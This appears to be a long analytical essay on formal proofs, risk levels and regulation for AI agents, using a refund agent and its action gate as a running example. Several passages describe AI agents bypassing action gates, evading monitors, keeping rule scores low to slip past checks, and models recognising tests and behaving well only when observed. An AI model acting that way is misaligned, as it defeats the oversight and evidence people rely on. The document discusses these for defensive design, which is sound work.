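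Specification remains difficult. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with theorem proving, but argued that the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. Experience with proofs about cryptography supports this. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) compares the attack on HAWK with the one on AES. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the secret key. The AES attack is a subtler speedup, so a formal proof would be useful, but the proof is only as good as the theorem statement, which often needs a human expert.

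The same difference applies to AI systems. If the refund gate's specification is wrong, the retailer will probably notice from its bank statements and can correct the rule. An error in a specification meant to prevent a rare disaster may go unnoticed until the disaster happens. AI can help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions disagree, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, but people still have to decide which version they meant.

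Easier proofs have helped least with modelling people. With AI, it can take little work to prove that a system is safe under every behaviour on a list, but people still have to choose the list. If it includes everything a customer might do after reading an email, no useful email can be proved safe.

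## What evidence do graduated rules ask for at each level?

Every guarantee depends on assumptions, so regulators and standards bodies have to decide how much evidence is enough and who judges it. Other industries have made these decisions for decades, and some of their standards tie formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) to numbered levels. The main rules for AI in late 2026 also use levels, but they don't require a proof or set a numerical limit on risk.

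### Levels in older industries

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that work continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. The standard also grades software techniques by level, and its 2010 edition grades formal proof as follows.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Formal proof of software |
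|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | Highly recommended |

Because the proof is "highly recommended" rather than "required" at SIL 4, a developer can leave it out but has to justify the decision to the safety assessor.

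The level a component needs depends on what else protects people. Suppose a company will accept a fatal overheating accident at a plant at most 5 times in a billion hours, or about once in 23,000 years. If only the temperature controller prevents the accident, the controller needs SIL 4. If a separate relief valve stops 99 out of 100 such accidents, the controller may fail 100 times as often, or 5 times in 10 million hours, which is SIL 2. The company then needs much less evidence about the controller, but it also needs evidence that the valve works and that one fault can't disable both. Similarly, an operator who puts an action gate around an AI agent needs less evidence about the agent, but also needs evidence that the gate works and that one fault can't disable both.

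The rates are hard to check for software. Engineers can measure how often hardware parts wear out, but software fails because of design mistakes, and tests can't show rates as low as those of SIL 4 in any practical time. IEC 61508 therefore calls for software developers to follow listed techniques instead of measuring a rate. Nobody has established that these techniques achieve the rate, so for software it is more of a goal. The standard also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

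Aviation authorities judge aircraft software by DO-178C, which assigns each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. A level A failure could cause a crash, while a level E failure has no effect on safety. Level A programs must meet 71 objectives, level D programs 26 and level E programs none. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must check more of the work. Regulators want a failure that could destroy an aircraft to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C doesn't set a failure rate for software at any level.

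DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers use formal proofs as evidence for many of these objectives, in place of some reviews and tests. Its use is optional at every level. The proof method must be sound, meaning it never confirms a property that might be false. Developers must also justify every assumption and still run some tests on the real computer. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for A380 software before the supplement existed.

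The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, do require proofs at the top two of their seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). EAL1 to EAL4 rely on tests and on reviews of increasingly detailed design documents. EAL5 requires a semi-formal description of the design, in a notation with restricted syntax and defined meanings. EAL6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy, with a proof that the model can't reach an insecure state. This model is much like the policy machine in containment verification. EAL7 adds formal descriptions of the product's interfaces and overall design, with proofs that the descriptions correspond to each other. It doesn't require a proof about the code itself, so the seL4 proof goes further in that respect.

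A high level under the Common Criteria shows how closely evaluators examined the manufacturer's claims, which can be narrow. Typical products at EAL7 are data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. Nobody has certified a general-purpose operating system such as Windows at that level. Since 2014, the countries that accept one another's certificates have generally done so only up to EAL2, so a manufacturer with a proof-based certificate from one country can't assume that others will accept it.

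### From safety levels to strong arguments

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, looked more like these standards than its present one does. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the first policy defined capability levels and the sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), that each would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

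One early rule required tests for dangerous capabilities to leave a safety margin equivalent to scaling a model up sixfold. According to the version history from Anthropic (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish this margin. Its techniques couldn't predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

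The thresholds also became hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's then-current threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps capability thresholds but no longer bases its requirements on safety levels. For each threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for a stated conclusion. Anthropic says this is because AI changes too fast to specify in advance which tests and protections will be adequate.

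Each successive threshold requires a stronger conclusion. When a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. When a model can replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons, the argument has to cover well-funded teams. For AI systems that could carry out sabotage, the argument may at first rest on their limited abilities, but later it will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on what the systems can do, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive people.

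The highest threshold concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. At this level, the argument must cover threats from state-backed attackers and the company's own staff, including the chief executive. The policy calls for "very high evidentiary standards" because AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it.

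None of these thresholds requires a proof or a maximum probability of catastrophe. The policy's few numbers only help define when a model has reached a threshold. The version history describes Anthropic's regular Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the policy's list of their contents requires only an analysis of the remaining risk. The main conclusions of the August 2026 report use phrases such as "very unlikely".

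Anthropic has since stated that it has met the highest threshold, so the strictest recommendations now apply. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if others don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development until it has the strong argument.

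The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. When the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must also approve it. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. The objection is fair, but the old policy also had a weakness. It required a margin that nobody knew how to measure, and the company gave way on the margin and kept going. Outsiders couldn't identify a similar retreat under the new policy, because they can't say in advance what evidence would count as a failure.

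### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. It has four risk categories and requires much evidence only for high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange for human oversight, and declare how accurate the system is.

The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This is the closest any current AI rules come to a numerical risk bound, but the provider chooses the threshold. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applications could decide that wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of qualified applicants is acceptable. About 60 tests without a wrong rejection would then support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the software stays within that limit.

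For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider also does the assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. The EU has postponed the Annex III obligations to December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate obligations since August 2025. Stricter obligations apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under a voluntary code of practice, developers define their own risk tiers and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept.

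The Act leaves room for formal evidence because much of the detail will come from European technical standards, and it presumes that a provider who follows them complies. A standard could accept a proof about an action gate as evidence of robustness without any change to the Act, much as DO-333 accepts proofs as evidence for aircraft software.

### The White House accord

The United States has chosen a voluntary arrangement without levels. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee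 oversee all of this.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies have since accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for these controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

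The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord, under which auditors assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A company could therefore pass with weak controls if they work as it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The January standards are internal to each company, so six companies could produce six different sets.

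The accord's companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an aim unusually well suited to proof. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the December commitments, which repeat this aim in similar words. If a company lists the systems a model may reach and sends every connection through an action gate, "unintended" access means access to any system not on the list, and a proof can show that the gate refuses it. The assumption that no connection bypasses the gate would still need testing, which would be useful work for the auditors. The companies have agreed to meet to develop standards, so one of them could propose this approach without waiting for a law.

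### Autonomy certificates and Singapore's framework

Rules for agents could tie the evidence they require to an agent's level of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates, which a third-party body would issue to an agent's developer. Other developers and agents could use the certificates to learn how the agent behaves. The certificates are meant to help with assessing risk and building multi-agent systems.

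The proposal separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention. Agency depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for its user's opinion has high agency and lower autonomy. Both matter to the evidence because the worst outcome depends mainly on the agent's tools, and the chance that someone intervenes depends on its autonomy.

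Agent benchmarks mostly measure whether agents complete tasks alone, so they do little to establish a level. *Levels of Autonomy* suggests tests in which a person works alongside the agent. It doesn't require formal evidence, but such evidence is easier to produce at the lower levels. At the approver level, for example, the refund agent can't pay until an employee agrees. An action gate can enforce this by refusing every payment without a matching approval record, and engineers could prove that it does. At the observer level, the user only watches, so there is no approval rule to verify. A certificate limiting an agent to a low level could therefore rest on a proof, while permission to operate at a high level would need other support, such as a spending cap or a test record.

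The definition of a user includes other AIs as well as people. If a second agent approves the payments, the proof about approval records is still valid but provides much less assurance.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its four parts cover assessing and limiting risks in advance, keeping people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. The framework recommends more caution when, for example, an agent can change data rather than only read it, its actions cannot be reversed, or it works more independently, but it sets no numbered levels of evidence. It recommends that organisations restrict the agent's tools and permissions, choose the points at which a person must approve an action, test the agent before use, introduce it gradually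 and then monitor it.

Singapore's framework also requires neither a proof nor a risk number, but its advice comes closer to formal assurance than Anthropic's thresholds do. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and permissions, which confines the agent to a defined set of actions, as a proof requires. An organisation that followed this advice would have done much of the work of specifying an action gate.

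### Proposals that would ask for more

Tegmark proposed the most demanding rule in his 2023 talk. He suggested that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this with the law on medicines, under which a company can't sell a drug without figures for how often patients suffer side effects.

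The comparison supports only the weaker version of his proposal. Drug regulators ask for trials rather than proofs, and trials support a statistical bound on how often patients have severe reactions. Researchers can already produce bounds of this kind for language models. The best typical result from C3LLM was 0 to 7 per cent, so a model that might give dangerous help in one conversation out of 15 could satisfy a law that demanded a quantitative bound without setting a maximum. The law would also need to define the harm and the conditions of use. Those conditions are harder to define than a drug's dose and disease, because a general system is meant for almost any use.

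In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead propose evolving limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding to control. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

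This is a simple form of graduated governance, but it needs a measure of capability that every company will accept. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure earlier in November and published the company's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as one good candidate among several. The article also quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who thinks perplexity is much better than counting computing power, since AI research increasingly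 improves how efficiently developers use their computers.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the figures he compared for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

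| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or adopt the wrong goals.

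His figures are also evidence against basing levels on computing power. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far less. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26, so it appears to miss most of them.

Kaplan concedes part of OpenAI's concern about monitoring, because models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. He still expects monitors to catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, if developers strengthen the monitors as the models grow. Instead of a single limit on loss, he prefers a combination of benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, resident outside auditors, and a waiting period before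 a company uses a new model internally to build its successor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls for laws along these lines, including risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the plan would let the government block unsafe models and make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing. The plan could also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have instead proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, under which a developer couldn't gain permission by supplying better evidence.

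OpenAI and Anthropic have moved from asking whether there should be thresholds to arguing about how to measure them. Neither company has proposed that passing a threshold should require a proof or a stated probability of failure.

### Should the top levels require formal evidence?

The best reason to require formal proof comes from Anthropic's own policy. At the highest threshold, AI systems may be producing the evidence about their own safety, and may be able to distort it. This could undermine even a strong argument made of test results, logs and expert judgement. A proof certificate avoids the problem because a small program can check it, whoever wrote it, and reject a false proof. People would still have to read the specification and inspect the assumptions, but that is much less material than the millions of records behind a Risk Report.

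Formal evidence also gives a regulator a specific claim to accept or reject. The regulator can decide whether a stated bound of 1 in 10 million is low enough, and critics can challenge each assumption behind it, whereas experts can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is "strong". Cost is a weaker excuse for not providing formal evidence than it was, since AI agents now verify ordinary software for a few dollars a line.

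Nobody can write the claims that matter most at the top levels in a form that a verifier could check. "No user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", for example, is a claim about what millions of people might do after a conversation. A law that required proof of it would in effect ban the systems, because no developer could comply. People who want a ban could argue for one openly, as Casar and Sanders do. If a law required a proof but didn't specify the claim, companies would choose an easy one. The data diodes certified at EAL7 deserve their certificates, but a chatbot company that proved an equally narrow claim about its product would tell the public very little.

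Requiring one method can also discourage better ones. The aviation standard accepts proofs but does not require them, and Altman and Brockman likewise want standards that allow for different technical approaches. A country that required proofs when others did not would put its companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI reports that pausing the training of its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". ARIA came to think that a timely international consensus on its verified workflow was less likely.

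Aviation engineers start from a possible crash, work out what each component must do to prevent it, and then collect the level of evidence that each component's role calls for. Regulators don't ask them to prove that the aircraft will never crash, though both sides of this argument tend to assume that a proof about AI would cover the system as a whole. The current AI rules mostly skip the step of working out what each component must do. Anthropic's policy, for example, goes almost directly from a capability to an argument about catastrophe.

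That step would identify parts of the system where a proof is feasible, such as the gate on an agent's actions, the software that keeps logs out of the AI's reach, and the controls on copying a model. Once an AI may act without approval, a rule could require proof certificates for these parts, and a numerical bound with a stated confidence for whatever depends on the model's judgement. Like the relief valve, a reliable gate would reduce the evidence needed about the model, but only for harm that has to pass through the gate. A model can explain to someone how to make a poison without sending the gate a request.

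## Does a guarantee survive when a system moves to a higher level?

A proof covers one system, with one set of permissions, in one setting. A promotion changes at least one of these, and the effect on the proof depends on which ones change. For the refund agent, some promotions take almost no work to verify, while others leave the old theorem true but irrelevant to the new risks.

### Raising the cap

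Suppose the retailer raises the agent's cap from $2,000 to $5,000 a day. The proof about the action gate doesn't depend on the cap being $2,000, so an engineer can replace that number with a variable C and prove the theorem once for every fixed cap. The retailer can then treat the cap as a setting. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, similarly recommends putting limits that change faster than behaviour into their own versioned "operating envelope", so that changing a number doesn't reopen the rest of the specification. The proof doesn't show whether the retailer can afford to lose $5,000 a day.

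The theorem covers a cap that stays fixed all day. Raising the cap at noon is also safe, because a total below the old cap is also below the new one. Lowering it is more dangerous. Suppose the gate has already approved $1,500 when the retailer cuts the cap to $1,000. The gate allows any request no larger than the cap minus the total, which is now minus $500, so it should refuse everything. But if it counts cents in 32-bit numbers that can't be negative, 100,000 − 150,000 wraps round to 4,294,917,296, and the gate approves almost any request.

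The original proof ruled out this wrap-around only because the total could never exceed the cap. To restore the proof, engineers have to treat a change of cap as another step that must preserve the invariant. For example, the gate could set the day's cap to the new figure or the total already approved, whichever is larger.

### Adding helpers

At its next level, the agent may start helper agents. If each helper gets its own copy of the gate with its own counter, the theorem holds for each copy, but k agents can together pay out k times the cap. With a $2,000 cap, five agents can pay out $10,000 a day. If helpers can start further helpers, the total has no limit.

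Similar overspending is common, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents exceeded their budgets. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, studied a team of three agents that had to share 20 command runs. The team overspent in all five trials, and still did in four out of five when the agents could see the running count. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team overspent, and average progress on the task didn't fall. Each condition had only five trials, but the software prevents overspending however many trials are run, because it refuses every run past the limit.

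For the refund agent, the equivalent is a single ledger that every payment passes through. The original proof then applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on who sends the requests. But every helper has to wait its turn and can't pay anything while the ledger is unreachable.

Alternatively, an agent can give each helper part of its own allowance and lose that part itself. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this keeps the total within the original budget. The software keeps an agent without helpers within its allowance. An agent with helpers spends part of its allowance and hands out the rest, so if every helper's branch stays within its allowance, the agent's whole branch does too. By induction, the same holds up to the first agent.

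The code that splits an agent's budget with its helpers has to be correct. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $2,000 could have given a helper -$1,000 and been left with $3,000.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a subtler failure, in which a lost message can cause overspending even when every division of the budget adds up. Suppose helpers A and B each receive $1,000, and B spends its share. A sends a $1,000 payment, but the bank's reply is lost, so the controlling software assumes that the payment failed and gives A's $1,000 to B, which spends it. A's payment then goes through, and the helpers have spent $3,000 in total, although they were originally given $2,000.

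Zhu and Wang address this by keeping an uncertain payment charged against the budget until authenticated evidence shows whether it happened. Some of the budget may therefore sit unused for a long time, or forever. Their proof assumes that every payment passes through a trusted gateway, that records survive crashes, and that the evidence is genuine. They also prove that helpers that lose contact with one another can't all keep access to the same unallocated money without risking an overspend, so a helper that must work while disconnected needs its own share in advance.

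The retailer might also replace the employee who approves refunds with a second agent. A wrong refund would then get through only if both agents made a mistake, which would be rare if their mistakes were independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested for independence on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed. Two agents that each fail on 10 per cent of tasks would both fail on 1 per cent if their failures were independent, but on about 9.5 per cent with this much overlap. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor made no reliable further difference. The tests used mid-sized open models on retail and financial tasks, so the size of the effect for the strongest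 models is unknown.

### Writing to customers

An agent with permission to send free text can cause effects that the cap doesn't describe. It could write to a customer, "We will refund you $9,000 next week." No payment has passed through the gate, so the theorem about the cap is still true. But the retailer may feel obliged to keep the promise, and an employee may then pay by bank transfer.

The gate could remove part of this risk by inserting every refund amount from its own records and rejecting any email in which the agent has typed a digit. The agent could still spell out "nine thousand dollars" or persuade a customer to drop a valid claim.

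A new permission can also break a guarantee that nobody had written down. An agent that cannot contact anyone outside the company can read every customer record without leaking one. Once it can send emails, its permission to read those records becomes dangerous. The review before a promotion therefore has to cover the agent's old permissions as well as the new one.

### A new model and a new permission

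The proof about the gate holds for every possible sequence of requests, so replacing the model behind the agent does not affect it. Evidence about the model's own decisions does not carry over to a new model. Bhardwaj and colleagues define a reliability certificate as valid only for the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that were tested, so a model upgrade invalidates it, even if the new model is better.

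| Change | Proof that total payments stay under the cap | Test evidence about the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cap | Holds with the new number | Weaker if larger refunds attract different claims |
| New model | Holds | Lapses |
| Helpers with separate counters | Fails | Lapses |
| Helpers with one ledger | Holds | Lapses |
| Free text to customers | Holds, but doesn't cover the new effects | Doesn't exist yet for the new task |
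| Sales in a second currency | Fails if the gate compares bare numbers | Weaker, because the customers are different |

In the last row, the setting changes while the agent stays the same. A gate that reads an amount of 2,000 without its currency would treat £2,000 as $2,000.

Qin and colleagues base a rule for robots that keep learning on the difference between models and permissions. The robot may change its memories, skills and model weights on its own, as long as their effects stay inside a fixed boundary. Anything that would widen the boundary needs the operator's signature.

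However, the proof assumes that every payment passes through the gate, and a model that is better at programming is more likely to find a way around it. Qin and colleagues tested different kinds of monitor against 32 disguised bypass attempts. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75 per cent through, while one that traced what each action touched let none through. The second result came from a constrained test environment with attacks known in advance. After a model upgrade, the retailer should attack the gate again with the new model, but it doesn't need a new proof.

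### Why the step itself has no proof

Most promotions are based on the assumption that an agent that did well at one level will do well at the next, but no theorem supports this. Suppose one refund agent always proposes correct refunds, and another does so only while an employee reads its proposals. Their records at the proposal stage will be identical, however long it lasts, and the difference will appear only after promotion. A proof that an agent is the first kind would have to be about the model itself, and nobody can yet prove such things about large models.

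Measured capability has a similar weakness. Whatever metric a rule uses, a model may be able to do more than it did under test conditions.

Both kinds of evidence become weaker if models recognise tests, which Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report names as a possible flaw in its own evidence. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well on those. Only the remaining tests are informative, so N clean tests support a failure rate in real use of about 3/((1 − r) × N) instead of 3/N. With 3,000 clean tests and r at 90 per cent, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With r at 100 per cent, the tests give no bound. The tester usually doesn't know r, and it is hard to estimate if the model hides its recognition.

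A test can also miss a change because its questions are the wrong ones. Qin and colleagues gave the same 24 questions about rules and permissions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models from different companies, and got identical answers, so this test would not have detected a supplier swapping one for the other. They argue that permission has to rest on the system's architecture because it concerns the future, while months of good behaviour are evidence about the past.

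Before a promotion, the retailer can still prove that the gate for the next level enforces that level's limits. This doesn't justify the promotion, but it limits the damage a mistaken promotion can do.

### Rules about whole sequences

Tether's labels catch leaks that build up over several permitted steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a more general check, which judges each step in light of everything before it. A policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step, and a record shared by all of the organisation's agents. It returns the probability that the proposed step breaks the rule. The same inputs must always give the same probability, so that an auditor can later reproduce every decision.

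For example, the score for sending an email could rise with the sensitivity of the most confidential file the agent has read during the task. The shared record is needed when two agents are involved, such as when one reads confidential data about a company and another trades its shares.

The software combines all the rules' scores into one. If two rules have scores of 10 and 20 per cent, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. Depending on the combined score, the step goes ahead, waits for a person's approval or is blocked. The organisation chooses a risk budget B and tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected number of tasks that end in a violation at or below B.

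This is a framework and not a theorem, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. It makes several assumptions:

- Every step passes through the checking software before it happens. An agent that can write and run its own code may get around this.
- The scores are true probabilities. In the working system that the paper describes, they are only ratings of severity, because the data to calibrate them doesn't exist yet.
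- Agents don't plan around the rules by keeping each step's score low.

The combined score equals the chance of breaking at least one rule only if the rules fail independently. If two rules flag the same leak at 50 per cent, the formula gives 75 per cent when the true chance is 50. A more serious problem is that the budget counts only the score at a task's last step. In the paper's example of a rule against leaks, a step that sends nothing outside scores zero. An agent could therefore email confidential data with a score below the blocking threshold, save a file, and finish the task with a score of zero. Adding up the scores of all the steps would close this gap but use up the budget faster.

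*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) also applies rules to an agent's whole record of tool calls, but splits each contract into an assumption and a guarantee. In its refund example, the guarantee is that the agent pays only within the authorised limit, and the assumption is that a separate service supplies valid authorisations. This split helps with promotions because a reviewer can check which assumptions the new level changes.

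### A bound on drift

Behaviour can also drift gradually without any promotion. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent a contract listing its starting conditions, the rules it must follow, and what the software does when the agent breaks one. It measures drift with a score D from 0 to 1. By default, 60 per cent of the score depends on how far the agent falls short of its rules, and 40 per cent on how much its mix of actions differs from that of a well-behaved reference session.

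The main theorem assumes that drift, D, follows the equation dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW. Drift builds up at rate α, corrections reduce it at rate γD, and σ dW is random noise. The average drift settles at α/γ, where the build-up and the corrections cancel out. The probability that drift is more than η above this average at a given moment is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

Suppose drift grows by 0.02 per turn, corrections remove 10 per cent of it per turn, and σ is 0.05. The average drift is then 0.2, and the chance of exceeding 0.5 is at most about 2.7 per cent. To lower this bound to 1 per cent, corrections must remove about 11.2 per cent of the drift per turn.

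The theorem is correct for any process that follows the equation, but there is no strong reason to think that an agent does. The equation assumes that drift builds up at a constant rate, but a new kind of fraud could change an agent's behaviour overnight. Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models and reports that drift stayed below 0.27, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the equation. In the follow-up, Bhardwaj and colleagues repeat the theorem and acknowledge that none of the paper's experiments estimates α, γ or σ.

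Even where the equation holds, the result is weaker than it looks. One of its main conclusions is that average drift stays below 1 when γ is larger than α, but the drift score can't exceed 1 by definition, so an operator needs a much lower target. The bound also applies to only one moment at a time, so a drift of 0.5 may be unlikely in any given turn but nearly certain to occur at some point in a year.

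A promotion changes the numbers that go into the bound. When the refund agent starts sending emails, its mix of actions will differ from the old reference session, so the score will show drift even if every email is perfect. The retailer then has to record a new reference session and has no evidence yet about α at the new level.

### Rules for moving up and down

No proof covers the step between levels, so promotion rules should make mistakes small and reversible. Four measures are workable with current tools, though each has drawbacks.

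Certificates can expire because their assumptions and any test results can become outdated, even if the proof is correct. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), on statistical risk control for language models, proves that its certifications are permanent if conditions stay exactly stable. An expiry date is therefore an estimate of how long conditions will stay close enough to those of the test. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that their results don't show how quickly a certificate loses its value, so for now the date is mostly a guess.

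Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a design in which permissions expire automatically. The owner signs a long-term permission with a maximum scope and a final date. This permission can't be used to make payments. Before each working cycle, the software uses it to create a short-lived permission tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. When the owner changes a rule, the change therefore applies from the next cycle, and nobody has to authorise the agent again. The design assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that no action runs until its permission has been checked. Kaul and colleagues haven't yet published test results. Refunds stop if the permission service fails or if someone forgets to renew the long-term permission.

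Operators can also require new verification after each relevant change. Kaptein and colleagues store a digital fingerprint of each agent's definition and check it at the start of every task, so the agent must be registered again if its prompt is edited or a tool is added. But the fingerprint stays the same if a supplier replaces the model and keeps its name, so the contract has to require the supplier to give notice of the replacement.

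Repeating a proof about the gate takes little work compared with retesting the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 95 per cent reliable agent from an 85 per cent reliable one takes about 58 sessions if testing stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, and 184 with a fixed sample. Staff who promote the agent as soon as the results look good will do so too often, unless they use a method designed for continuous monitoring. People also tire of approving changes. Qin and colleagues warn that signatures become a ritual if they are required too often, and suggest lighter approval for routine changes within limits agreed in advance.

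A risk budget shared by all agents stops several small promotions from adding up to a large risk. Suppose the retailer accepts an average of one serious mistake a month across all its agents. If the agents now use 0.7 of this, including 0.1 for the refund agent, and a promotion would raise the refund agent's share to 0.5, the total would be 1.1, so the promotion has to wait until another agent's share falls. The sum is correct even when agents fail together, but the average doesn't show whether mistakes come in clusters. Ten agents that run on the same model might make no mistakes for nine months and ten in the next, and the retailer might not be able to absorb ten in one month. The budget also needs realistic estimates for every agent, and someone has to decide whose work stops when it runs out, which Kaptein and colleagues leave open.

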